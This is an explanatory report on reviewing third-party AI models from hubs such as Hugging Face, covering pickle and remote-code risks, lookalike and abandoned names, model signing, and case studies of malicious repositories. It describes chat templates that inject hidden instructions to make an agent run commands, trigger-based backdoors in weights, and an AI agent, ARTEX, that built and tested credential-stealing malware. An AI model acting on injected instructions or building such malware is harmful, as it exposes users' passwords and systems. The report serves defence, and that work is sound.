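# Security review of third-party AI code and pre-trained models from public repositories

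## What a model repository contains and what a security review looks for

In a security review of a third-party AI model, a developer or company checks the download for anything potentially harmful before using the model. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so engineers and companies reuse pre-trained models, which other people have trained and published. They find most of these models on model hubs, which are public websites where anyone can publish or download a model.

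Hugging Face, the largest hub, keeps each model in a repository, a folder of files with its full change history. Repositories are built on Git, the system that programmers use to track versions of source code. The security researcher Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, counted 3,273,389 public model repositories there on 26 November 2026. The chip maker Nvidia says the site has more than 18 million users and that more than 200,000 companies use it.

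On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. By late October, the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). As of 4 December, the deal still needed regulators' clearance and was planned to close in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*).

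### The files in a repository

The repository for Qwen3-8B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen team, is an ordinary example. It takes up 16.4 GB, nearly all of it weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, which are split across five files of up to about 4 GB each. The 728-byte `config.json` describes the model's design, such as its number of layers and vocabulary size. The even smaller `generation_config.json` sets defaults for producing text. The 1.67 MB `merges.txt` is part of the tokenizer, which cuts text into fragments called tokens and gives each one a number. The repository also contains a licence and a `README.md`, which serves as the model card, the page that visitors to the hub read first.

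The README, the licence and the two settings files total about 29 kB. A programmer can review changes to ordinary software line by line, but reading this way covers only a tiny share of the download here. Hugging Face's *Xet*, which describes the hub's storage system, reports that, unlike ordinary code, model files run to gigabytes or more and people cannot read them as they stand.

Chat models also need a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. A language model only continues a sequence of tokens, so the template has to mark where the user's message ends and where the reply should begin. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which are built on the same base model but use different markers and would perform far worse with the wrong ones. The template is usually stored in `tokenizer_config.json`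 or in its own file, `chat_template.jinja`.

Some repositories also contain Python files. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, includes the code for many model designs, and publishers can supply the code for designs it lacks. The file list in Hugging Face's *Duplicate from moonshotai/Kimi-K2.6*, a copy of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, includes two Python configuration files, a chat template and a deployment guide. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came without a chat template. Its prompt format was in a Python file that users could access only by agreeing to run the publisher's code, according to *Add chat_template.jinja, byte-exact with apply_chat_template*, a proposed fix on the model's page. The rule "never run the publisher's Python" is therefore sound but hard to follow with some legitimate models.

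A publisher can also add setup scripts that install other software or start a demonstration. These scripts run when a person follows the instructions in the README, not when Transformers loads the model.

### From download to first answer

With Transformers, one line of Python, `AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("Qwen/Qwen3-8B")`, downloads and loads a model. A similar line loads the tokenizer. Hugging Face's *Loading models* and *Customizing models* explain most of what happens when these lines run.

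1. The library picks a version. Unless the user names one, it takes `main`, Hugging Face's default, which normally means whatever the publisher uploaded last. Nothing of the publisher's has run yet.
2. The library reads `config.json` and chooses the matching model code. Here it *interprets* the publisher's content, as data.
3. An entry called `auto_map` in the configuration can point to custom Python classes. If the user has set `trust_remote_code=True`, the library imports those files and the publisher's code *runs*, with all the permissions of the user who started it.
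4. The library builds the model with random weights and replaces them with the published ones. It prefers Safetensors, a format that stores only arrays of numbers and their descriptions. If the weights are in pickle, Python's own storage format, loading means following a list of instructions that can call functions, so the publisher's content can *run* here as well.
5. The user types a message, and the chat template *runs* to build the text for the model. It runs again before every reply.
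6. The model computes an answer from that text. The published weights now determine what comes out.
7. Somebody reads the answer, or an agent acts on it. An agent is a program that lets a model use tools, such as a command line.

The remote-code setting in step 3 has failed at least once. GitLab's advisory database lists a 2026 flaw in Transformers that let an attacker's Python modules run even when the victim had explicitly turned remote code off. A review that relies on this setting therefore also depends on having a corrected version of the library.

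### What the three main formats can hold

Step 4 depends on the file format. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides formats into code-based ones, which contain instructions for rebuilding objects, and data-based ones, which store everything in a fixed layout. Pickle is code-based, while Safetensors and GGUF, a single-file format popular for running language models on one's own computer, are data-based.

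| Format | Can loading the file run code? | What else can it carry? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Yes, including calls to almost any Python function | Almost any Python object |
| Safetensors | No | A header describing the arrays, with room for free-form text |
| GGUF | Reading the weights runs none, but the program using the model runs the chat template | Settings, tokenizer, chat template, and extra bytes after the weights |

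These answers describe the formats as designed, and a bug in a loading program is a separate risk. Safetensors leaves an attacker the least room. PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes a plain text header followed by raw numbers, with a 100 MB limit on the header so that a malformed file cannot exhaust the computer's memory. Docs.rs' *Crate safetensors* requires the free-form text to be simple pairs of names and values. Düzgün notes that the loader also rejects a file whose declared arrays do not fill it exactly, which stops anyone from adding a program to the end.

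The GGUF specification, in Debian's *gguf.md*, calls for one file with all the information needed to load a model, so the chat template is in the same file as the weights. GGUF loaders read only the byte ranges that the header points to, so a file with hidden data appended to the end still works normally.

Two studies give very different figures for how often a reviewer will encounter pickle. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025, identifying formats by file extension. It found pickle models in 44.9% of them. Some of these repositories also held a Safetensors copy, which is safer and which Transformers loads by default, but other tools can still load the pickle file. Others had only pickle, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded.

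Qin and colleagues looked only at newer repositories, created between 1 July 2025 and 30 June 2026, again with more than 1,000 monthly downloads. Of these 10,023 repositories, 929 (9.3%) contained pickle files. Their criteria were also stricter. When Hugging Face had no valid scan result for a suspect file, they checked whether loading it required pickle, and they excluded 580 files that did not.

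The 44.9% and 9.3% figures cover different sets of models, so they do not show a drop of that size in little more than a year. The March 2025 sample includes models of every age, some published before Safetensors appeared in September 2022. The later sample leaves out every older repository, even those that are still widely downloaded. Pickle is probably much more common in old models than in new ones. However, the most popular pickle file among the new repositories came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million monthly downloads, so a recent date and a famous publisher do not rule pickle out.

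### Four routes to harm

The most direct attack is to include code that runs when the model is loaded, either as pickle instructions or in custom Python files. The ordinary loading call is enough to trigger it, so the damage can be done before the model produces any output.

A publisher can also get the user to run malicious code. The README may present a script as a normal installation step, or the model's reply may contain a command to copy into a terminal. The weights can be clean in such a case, so a check of only the weights file would pass the repository.

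A malicious chat template can also insert instructions into the model's input that the chat window will not show. In one of Hugging Face's chat template examples, a developer knowingly adds an opening instruction to answer in the style of a pirate, and the model does so. A malicious template can add its own instruction in the same way. If the model is running as an agent, that instruction can lead it to run a command on the user's machine.

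The last route is behaviour trained into the weights. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For instance, a coding model might write insecure programs when a request contains a particular phrase. Reviewers can't find the backdoor by looking for a script or a suspicious function name, because it is spread through the same billions of weights that produce the model's normal behaviour.

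Attackers can combine a hidden program with a malicious template. In November 2026, Düzgün found GGUF models that had a Windows program hidden after the weights and a template that made the model print the command to start the program.

### What an attacker gains, and what it takes

Code that runs on a developer's machine can usually read what the developer can read. That often includes passwords, access tokens for private code and keys to cloud accounts, which an attacker can use to copy data or run up computing bills. Kellas and colleagues report that the malicious pickle models researchers have found on Hugging Face collected details of the victim's system, stole credentials or opened reverse shells, which are connections from the victim's computer to the attacker's that let the attacker type commands on it. GitLab's advisory lists servers that answer model requests, research notebooks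 and automated build systems as high-risk, and warns that attackers may move from a compromised machine through a company's network or install lasting access.

An attacker can do less with input text or trained behaviour alone, because a model that only produces text cannot open a file. The attacker can still use either one to manipulate the model's answers or get insecure code into a product, and if the model is an agent, to reach anything its tools can access.

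A malicious publisher needs only an account on the hub, with no prior access to the victim. They can choose a name close to a trusted one, write a persuasive model card, upload whatever files they like, and replace them weeks later, once people have started to rely on the model. They cannot make anyone download the repository, set `trust_remote_code=True` or paste a command, so a review is most likely to prevent harm if it happens before the victim takes those steps.

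### The reviewer's basic tools

Static analysis means examining files without running them. Kellas and colleagues used it to list the functions that the pickle models in 1,426 repositories would call, without loading the models. Dynamic analysis means running files in isolation and recording what they do. Qin and colleagues used a simple form of it when they tried loading doubtful files inside a container, a closed-off environment on the computer, to see whether loading them involved pickle.

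A scanner inspects model files and labels them safe, suspicious or unsafe. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless files that it flags. In one of Qin and colleagues' tests, PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses for pickle files, flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, a rate of 25.1%. A scanner's false-negative rate is the share of malicious files that it fails to flag, so a scanner that missed 5 of 100 malicious files would have a rate of 5%.

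Even a low false-positive rate is a problem when malicious files are rare. Düzgün searched the GGUF files on the whole hub and found five malicious models. A scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of 3.27 million repositories would produce more than 32,000 false alarms.

Pinning means fixing a download to one exact version, using either its commit identifier (the code Git gives to each saved change) or a file hash (a fingerprint computed from the file's contents). Hugging Face's guide does this for a small image model by adding `revision="ed94a7c6247d8aedce4647f00f20de6875b5b292"` to the loading call, so that later changes to the publisher's Python are not loaded automatically. A colleague who loads the pinned model next month gets the same files that the reviewer checked. Pinning does not help if that version was already malicious, and it cannot establish that the repository's account belongs to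 the company named on the page.

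## The fake OpenAI Privacy Filter of May 2026: names, popularity and signatures

In late April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal details in text, on Hugging Face as `openai/privacy-filter`. About two weeks later, an imitation, `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, reached the site's list of trending models, and Hugging Face disabled it (The Hacker News, 2026). The AI security company HiddenLayer had found the malicious code on 7 May and alerted Hugging Face. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains how the attack worked.

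### From the model card to the stolen passwords

The attackers copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's PDF. They added only an instruction to download the whole repository and run `start.bat` on Windows or `loader.py` on Linux and macOS. Many legitimate repositories include a setup script, so most users would not have found the request strange.

`loader.py` first ran a decoy that set up a fake model and made-up data, then printed invented training progress. Next it ran `_verify_checksum_integrity`, a function whose name suggests a check for damaged files. The function turned off the security check on web connections, decoded a disguised web address, fetched a short document from that address and passed a command from the document to PowerShell, a Windows command line. The script hid the PowerShell window and suppressed any error message. On Linux and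 macOS the PowerShell step failed silently, so users there would have seen only the decoy.

On Windows, the command downloaded a second script, which asked for administrator rights, excluded the next download from Microsoft's antivirus scans and launched it through a scheduled task whose name resembled that of the Edge browser's updater. This final download was a 1.07 MB program that collected browser passwords and login cookies, Discord data, cryptocurrency wallets, sensitive files and screenshots, and sent them to the attackers. It also checked for signs that it was running in a virtual machine, which analysts use to test malware.

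The second script deleted the scheduled task within seconds, so the task could not restart the program after a reboot, but any passwords already stolen remained exposed. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run a file from the repository on Windows to wipe the machine and replace every password, key and token stored on it. Stolen login cookies can let a thief into an account even if the account requires a second step at login.

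The attack would have worked even if a reviewer had insisted on Safetensors, scanned every weights file and left `trust_remote_code` off, because the user started `loader.py` by hand. HiddenLayer also found six earlier repositories under the account `anthfu`, all uploaded on 24 April, with a nearly identical loader that fetched its commands from the same address. Five of the six had GGUF in their names.

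The April and May loaders had different file hashes, so a blocklist of known malicious files would have missed the May loader even if someone had caught the April one in time to list it.

### What ordinary checks would have found

The account name alone should have been enough to identify the fake. OpenAI publishes under `openai`, and a link from OpenAI's own website would have taken users to that account. Users cannot rely on the hub to make this check for them. Hugging Face has defences against many of the risks of reusing models, but *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found them incomplete or not widely adopted.

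The repository's age was another clue. It collected its downloads and likes in under 18 hours, so it had probably been public for less than a day, yet a different account had released the model it offered about two weeks earlier. Newness alone would not be suspicious, since honest releases are also new at first.

The copy's model card differed substantially from the original's in only one place, the instruction to run `start.bat` or `loader.py`. A reviewer who compared the two cards with a text comparison tool would have found this in seconds and known which files to open next.

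Reading `loader.py` takes some knowledge of Python and the patience to read past the decoy. A program that loads a model has no good reason to turn off connection security, disguise a web address, or download a command and pass it to PowerShell. A reviewer who saw any one of these could have rejected the code without reading further.

Checking the account is less reliable for converted models. Volunteers often convert a company's model to GGUF and publish it under their own names, so a user looking for `Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-APEX-GGUF` might not expect to find it under Qwen's account. The `anthfu` repositories fitted this pattern. The file list is a better guide in such cases. A GGUF file should not need a separate script, so a `loader.py` that the user must run is a reason to investigate.

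### Downloads and likes as evidence

Before Hugging Face removed it, the fake had about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes and ranked first on the trending list. The downloads averaged nearly four a second for 18 hours. HiddenLayer thought the numbers were almost certainly inflated.

The evidence is strongest for the likes, because each one comes from a named account. Of the 667 accounts that left likes, 504 had names consisting of a first name, a last name and three digits, and another 153 had an adjective, a noun and four digits. Real people do pick names like these, but it is hard to believe that 657 out of 667 did so by chance. Some of the suspect accounts also followed `anthfu`.

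The evidence that the download count was inflated is more indirect, because there is no list of who downloaded the repository. An attacker who had set up hundreds of accounts to like a repository could easily have written a script to download it repeatedly. Some of the downloads may have been real, and HiddenLayer does not estimate how many.

Nobody can work out the number of infected machines from the 244,000 downloads. One script can account for thousands of downloads, and a person who downloaded the files was harmed only if they ran one of them on Windows. HiddenLayer does not give a number of infected machines either.

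The numbers still helped the attackers. Topping the trending list exposes a repository to people who were not looking for it, and a high download count suggests that many others have used the model without trouble. A reviewer should give the count no weight as evidence of safety, because even 244,000 genuine downloads would not mean that anyone had read `loader.py`.

### Lookalike names

Typosquatting means registering a name that people will mistake for a trusted one. *TypoSmart* (2025), which presents a system for detecting such names, gives the example `qooqle-bert/bert-base-uncased`, where q replaces each g in "google". The paper attributes the problem to permissive naming rules, since the major sites for sharing software let anyone register a name that nobody holds.

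In *Exploring Typo Squatting Threats in the Hugging Face Ecosystem*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared the names of 1,020,755 Hugging Face models with those of the 100 most downloaded and found 1,574 potentially malicious lookalikes. Only 10.4% of these, about 164 models, showed suspicious or harmful characteristics. They also examined 127,011 organisations and found 302 with lookalike names, of which 4.8%, or about 14, showed explicit malicious intent.

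The 1,574 names are best treated as leads to investigate, not as a count of attacks. Many similar names have an innocent explanation, such as a user who uploads a modified copy of a famous model and keeps most of its title. Blocking every lookalike would block far more legitimate uploads than impostors.

A comparison with the most downloaded models can also miss a case like Privacy Filter, because a model released two weeks ago may not be in the top 100 yet. The fake repository copied the model name exactly, and `Open-OSS` differs from `openai` by four edits, while `qooqle` differs from `google` by two. A program that looks for small spelling changes would probably rank `Open-OSS` as less suspicious than `qooqle`. People may well have found the name convincing, though, since OpenAI had already used "oss" in the name of its gpt-oss models.

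### Abandoned names

An attacker can also take over a name that used to be genuine. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from Palo Alto Networks' threat research group Unit 42, showed how this works on Hugging Face.

Programs refer to a model by its account and model name, such as `openai/privacy-filter`. When an organisation deleted its Hugging Face account, the account name became available again. Anyone could then register it, create a model with the old name and wait for programs that still used that name to download it. The developers of those programs had chosen the right model and spelled its name correctly.

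If the owner had deleted the account without transferring the model, downloads failed until the attacker brought the name back, and a developer might have noticed the interruption. If the owner had first transferred the model to another account, perhaps after a company takeover, Hugging Face redirected requests to the new address and downloads kept working. Once the attacker registered the old name and uploaded a model there, the redirect stopped and developers received the attacker's files without interruption.

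Saraf and Balassiano tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Vertex AI let customers deploy selected Hugging Face models in a few steps, and a green tick marked the models that Google had verified could be deployed. Some models with a tick belonged to accounts that no longer existed. The researchers registered one of these account names, recreated the model with a reverse shell inside and deployed it through Vertex AI. They gained access to the container running the model, which had only limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. The same method worked on Azure AI Foundry, where they obtained the permissions of the server hosting the model. They removed the malicious content after each test.

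Saraf and Balassiano also searched GitHub and found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could register. Some of these references were in default settings and example notebooks, where a developer may not think to look. Google, which had heard of the problem in February 2025, began scanning daily for models whose owners had disappeared and blocking their deployment. When the researchers published their findings in September 2025, they wrote that the general risk remained.

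Pinning works well against this attack. Git computes a commit identifier from the files and their history, so an attacker who recreates the repository with different files cannot reproduce the old identifier. A program that requests the pinned version gets an error instead of the attacker's model. Saraf and Balassiano also recommend keeping private copies of important models, so that programs no longer depend on the hub account.

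### The fake Qwen2 models of October 2026

The attackers in a more recent campaign used a well-known model name but not a convincing account name. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reports that an investigation by the company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven Hugging Face accounts. The repositories posed as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. The campaign began in September and targeted people who run models on their own GPU servers.

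The most popular, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, contained no real model. It held a script that ran if the user had set `trust_remote_code=True`. The script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever somebody stopped it. It also removed miners left by other attackers. Some versions opened a reverse shell as well, so deleting the miner was not enough to make a server safe.

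Here too, checking the publisher and the file list would have been enough. The account was not Qwen's, and the repository had no working model, so users had no reason to run it. Hugging Face's automated checks did not flag it. Scanners from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and missed what the Python script was doing.

Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, deleted the first group of accounts after complaints, but another 19 repositories appeared within days. When Antipov wrote on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked the main model, but a copy was still available under a different account. A reviewer who relies only on a list of banned accounts will always be behind, because attackers can open new ones.

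`MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny` had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, out of more than 32,000 for the whole campaign. Pluto Security warned against treating the downloads as a count of infected servers. It estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in the cryptocurrency Pearl. The researchers also saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining at the same time and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator intervened. Unlike the download count, the payments and mining show that the code ran on real machines, but they do not show how many victims there were.

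### How signing a model works

The checks so far depend on a person noticing something odd. An attacker can replace an open model with something malicious, so *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn et al., 2025) argues that publishers should sign their models with Sigstore, a system already used for open-source software. Users could then check where the files came from.

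The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, has a standard for this called OpenSSF Model Signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes it as a signature format based on hashes of the individual files in a model's folder. With Sigstore, the process works roughly as follows.

1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file and puts the file names and hashes in a list. If one byte changes in one of Qwen3-8B's five weights files, that file's hash no longer matches the list.
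2. The publisher logs in through an existing account, for example with Google or GitHub. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a temporary signing key to that identity.
3. The software signs a hash of the list with the key. As *Sentry* (2025) explains, Sigstore always signs a short hash of the content and not the content itself, so even a very large model needs only a small signature.
4. Sigstore records the signature and the identity in a public log. OpenAI, for instance, could watch the log for signatures that somebody else had made in its name.
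5. The user downloads the model and the signature, computes the hashes again, compares them with the list and verifies the signature.
6. The user checks that the signer is the one they expected.

According to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), the standard also lets publishers sign with their own ordinary key instead of Sigstore's temporary keys, or with a chain of certificates, in which a trusted authority vouches for the key.

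Protection against impostors depends on step 6, which is easy to skip. An impostor can write anything in a model card, so the user has to learn the right identity from somewhere other than the repository, such as the company's website. If OpenAI had signed every file of Privacy Filter, and a user's software had accepted only OpenAI's signature and refused any file missing from the signed list, the result would have depended on what the attackers uploaded.

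| What the attackers upload | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| No signature | Fails |
| OpenAI's own files and signature, with a changed README and an added `loader.py` | Fails, because the README's hash is wrong and `loader.py` is not on the list |
| A new signature from the attackers' own account | The signature is valid, but the check fails because the signer is not OpenAI |
| A new signature from a stolen OpenAI signing account | Passes |

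Signing would also help with abandoned names, because a stranger who registers an old Hugging Face account name does not gain control of the former owner's signing identity. This protection can fail if that identity was an email address on a domain that has lapsed, since the stranger may be able to buy the domain too.

The signature has to cover the whole repository. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) presents an attack through files around the weights, such as templates, and notes that publishers often sign only some of their files. If OpenAI had signed only the weights, the attackers could have included those weights unchanged, and the signature check would have passed even with `loader.py` in the same repository. A signature on the full release, checked when the model is used, would prevent the paper's attack.

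### How widely publishers and users sign and check

By July 2025, Nvidia was signing every model it published in NGC, its software catalogue, according to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, from July 2026, reports that checking a signature at download is still a manual step. Red Hat, a business software company, distributes a tool that checks signatures automatically before a model starts on a server cluster, but only for jobs an administrator has labelled for it.

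Signing is less advanced on open hubs. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* reported in August 2026 that publishers there rarely sign a whole release, because developers treat templates and settings as code they will keep changing. A company that accepted only fully signed models would therefore be unable to use much of Hugging Face. While full signatures remain rare, a missing one is weak evidence against a publisher.

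Signatures are also harder to use with converted models. Many people run models in quantized form, with the weights rounded to less precise numbers so that the model fits on a smaller computer. Quantizing changes the files, so the original publisher's signature no longer matches them. The volunteer who quantized the model can sign the new files, but that signature identifies only the volunteer.

A provenance record can fill part of this gap by stating where a model came from, such as which base model and datasets went into it. CycloneDX, a standard for listing software components, has a version for models and datasets. Meiklejohn and colleagues also want publishers to be able to prove facts about their training data.

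A signed record shows who made a statement, but the statement may still be false. The owner of `anthfu` could have signed a note calling a file a faithful conversion of a Qwen model. A reviewer who doubts such a note can convert the official weights with the same software and settings, then compare the hashes. If they match, the reviewer no longer has to trust the signer. If they differ, the cause may be harmless, such as a different version of the conversion program.

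### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature that passes every check shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. Someone who breaks into a hub can swap the files but cannot make the publisher's signature match them. After an attack, investigators can use the signatures to tell exactly which files the publisher released.

A valid signature is not evidence that the files are harmless. The attackers behind the fake Privacy Filter could have opened an email account, signed their repository with Sigstore and advertised it as signed. A user who saw only the words "signature valid" might have felt safer. A well-known company can also unknowingly sign a harmful model, for example if it started from tampered weights. The signature would be genuine, and the company's name would make people less likely to check the model.

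Signing and pinning also fix only the contents of the repository, and `loader.py` fetched the harmful command from a public website for sharing short documents. The attackers could replace the command there whenever they liked. Even if a user had pinned the commit, verified the signature and confirmed that every hash matched, the unchanged script could have done something different each time it ran.

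## The ARTEX models of November 2026: Python code that ships with a model

The fake Privacy Filter worked only if the user ran `loader.py` by hand. A repository with custom model code doesn't need that step, because the loading library runs the publisher's Python automatically if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. On 24 November 2026, an AI agent published two models designed to use this feature to steal passwords and keys.

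### Why some models need their own Python files

Transformers already has the code for common model designs, so most repositories need only a short settings file. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) explains that newer language models often have parts that settings cannot describe, such as a new way of representing each token's position in the text. The publisher then has to supply Python that applies the weights correctly, or every user would have to write their own.

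The study looked for such code on five hubs. It counted any repository with the hub's `custom_code` tag or a Python file with a name that loading libraries usually import. On Hugging Face, 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories qualified, or 1.74%. The share was 3.20% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope. All 42 repositories on the two small hubs, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub, had custom code.

A company could therefore refuse custom code and still use more than 98% of the models on Hugging Face. But the rest include some that engineers badly want. The study's example is DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model whose release in January 2025 coincided with a jump in new custom-code repositories. Transformers sometimes adds its own code for a popular design later, so reviewers can check whether a model still needs the publisher's files.

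### What `auto_map` and `trust_remote_code` do

The `auto_map` entry in `config.json` connects the library to the publisher's Python. This harmless example belongs to an imaginary model called `example/tiny`:

```json
{"auto_map": {
  "AutoConfig": "configuration_tiny.TinyConfig",
  "AutoModelForCausalLM": "modeling_tiny.TinyModel"}}
```

In each entry, the part before the dot names a Python file, and the part after it names a class in that file. Suppose a user calls `AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("example/tiny", trust_remote_code=True)`.

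1. Transformers downloads `config.json` and finds `auto_map`. None of the publisher's code has run yet.
2. It downloads and imports `configuration_tiny.py`. Importing a Python file runs every statement in it that is outside a function, so a malicious line at the top of the file runs now, even if `TinyConfig` is harmless.
3. It uses `TinyConfig` to read the settings, then imports `modeling_tiny.py` in the same way.
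4. It builds the model with `TinyModel`, and only then reads the weights.

If the user has not allowed the publisher's code to run, Transformers uses its own code for the model's design. If it has none, it refuses to load the model or asks the user for permission.

If the user permits it to run, the publisher's Python can do anything that the user's own programs can. Siddiq and colleagues read more than 600 developer discussions and found that many people misunderstood the setting that gives this permission. Some thought it only let the library read a model's descriptive data. Others confused it with pinning, which does not limit what the code can do.

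None of the five hubs isolates custom code while a model loads. Hugging Face scans uploads and gives some organisations a verified badge, but the badge confirms the organisation's identity, not that anyone has audited the code.

### The two ARTEX models

ARTEX is an offensive agent, a program in which a language model plans and carries out attacks. On 9 November, *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported the security company Check Point's findings on how criminals were using it. Two weeks later, JFrog Security Research described an ARTEX agent that was publishing models on Hugging Face, in a report summarised in ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). JFrog had high confidence that the agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had built, uploaded and tested the malware itself. Nobody has identified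 the person directing it.

The first model, `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, was named like a modified version of Meta's small Llama model, but its files contained a program for stealing credentials. Its `auto_map` pointed to the attacker's Python code. The agent had also put the same program in two pickle files and added a separate attack to the chat template.

The program collected environment variables, the named settings that often hold passwords and access keys for server software. It also took any token for controlling a Kubernetes cluster (a group of servers that run containers) and recorded details of the machine's processes, disks, network and GPUs.

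It then uploaded the results as a new file to the attacker's Hugging Face repository, using a key written into the code. Many companies let their model servers connect to Hugging Face, so a firewall that blocked unfamiliar websites might have let this upload through. ThreatRoundup recommends letting such servers download from Hugging Face but blocking uploads to it.

Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine. The program worked and published the agent's OpenAI key, database password and task list. According to the list, the agent was also running a phishing server and a pool of home internet connections for relaying traffic.

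The same account then uploaded nine malformed repositories to probe how the library loads tokenizers. Five hours after the first model, it uploaded `mistral-7b-utterance` under a new name. This model had no weights, so scanners for pickle files had nothing to inspect, and Hugging Face showed no warning. This version looked for model folders and database settings that suggest the attacker was targeting one particular model-serving platform.

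Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog found no data in the locations meant to hold stolen data, and knew of no real victim.

A reviewer could have rejected both models without reading any code. Transformers has its own code for Llama and Mistral, so an ordinary modified version of either doesn't need Python files. A reviewer could have caught the fake Qwen2 models of October the same way. A model with 7 billion parameters also usually takes up about 14 GB, so a repository with no weights cannot contain one. The attacker's files had names like `configuration_evil.py` and `modeling_evil.py`, but future attackers will probably choose less obvious names.

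### Reading the publisher's Python

If a model needs custom code, somebody should read that code before setting `trust_remote_code=True`. The reviewer starts with the files listed in `auto_map`, then reads every file they import, because a clean model file can import a malicious one.

Siddiq and colleagues traced these connections automatically and found that 67,009 of 128,487 Python files could run during loading. Following the imports can therefore roughly halve the number of files to read, but automatic tracing may miss an import whose name the program computes only at runtime.

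An `auto_map` entry can also point to another repository, whose name appears before the file name, separated by two hyphens. That repository needs a review too, and it needs to be pinned separately with `code_revision` because `revision` pins only the model's repository.

Most legitimate model code does arithmetic on arrays. The operations in this table are less common and deserve a closer look.

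| What to look for | Names to search for | A possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Network calls | `requests`, `urllib`, `socket`, `huggingface_hub` | Downloading a vocabulary file |
| Reads of environment variables | `os.environ`, `os.getenv` | Choosing a GPU or cache folder |
| Started processes | `subprocess`, `os.system` | Compiling faster GPU code |
| Decoded strings | `base64`, `fromhex` | Reading an image stored as text |
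| Text run as code | `eval`, `exec` | Interpreting a setting, though safer methods exist |
| Imports made at run time | `importlib`, `__import__` | Using an optional package if the user has it |

A single match proves little, so the reviewer has to trace where the data goes. An image model may legitimately decode a string and pass the result to an image library, but if the code passes the result to `exec`, the publisher has hidden a program in the string. Reading one environment variable to choose a GPU is also normal, but the ARTEX program copied all of them and sent them over the network, which no model needs to do to load.

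Comparing a model's code with the official version is often quicker than reading it all. One attack Siddiq and colleagues describe is a malicious fork, in which the attacker copies a good model, changes its Python and presents the result as an improved version. If a volunteer publishes a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, its `configuration_deepseek.py` should match DeepSeek's own file or differ in ways that the volunteer can explain. A text comparison tool shows which lines have changed, so the reviewer only has to read those.

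The comparison fails if an attacker has taken over the official account, because the official file is then the malicious one. The repository's change history can still help, because a reviewer who approved last month's version can compare it with today's and ask why an otherwise unchanged model now needs network access.

### What general code analysers find

Siddiq and colleagues used four existing tools that search code for security problems to check the Python that could run during loading. Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL look for insecure programming habits, while YARA compares files with patterns taken from known malware and other file types. These are the results for the 36,697 Hugging Face repositories with custom code.

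| Tool | Repositories flagged | Most frequent alert | Its share of the tool's alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 2,824 (7.70%) | An `assert` statement, which stops the program if a condition is false | 78.16% |
| Semgrep | 1,691 (4.60%) | Use of the NumPy library in PyTorch code | 42.29% |
| CodeQL | 1,894 (5.16%) | A comparison whose timing might reveal a secret | 98.48% |
| YARA | 2,562 (6.98%) | A file format for 3D visualisation | 82.54% |

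Almost none of these findings help a reviewer find an attacker. Honest programmers routinely use `assert`, and a match with a 3D file format in a Python repository is probably a coincidence. The study cites earlier work in which 90.79% of Bandit's alerts were correct, but a correct alert about an `assert` statement is not evidence of malice.

Some of the rarer alerts are more useful. Semgrep found 494 uses of `eval`, which runs text as code. Bandit found 3,803 places where code downloads something from Hugging Face without pinning its version. Even if a reviewer pins the repository containing that code, the code could download a different file next month because it fetches the latest version.

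The researchers also tried ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit, which mostly inspect stored model files. None of them reported anything in the code that runs during loading. This is consistent with the result for the second ARTEX model, which had only code and passed without a warning.

The study did not test any of these tools on known malicious repositories, so it gives no false-negative rate. *Models Are Codes* (2024) provides the best available hint about how rare attacks are. It presents MalHug, a tool that follows data through a program and also matches suspicious patterns. Over more than three months, MalHug checked more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets on a copy of Hugging Face at the Chinese company Ant Group. It found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts.

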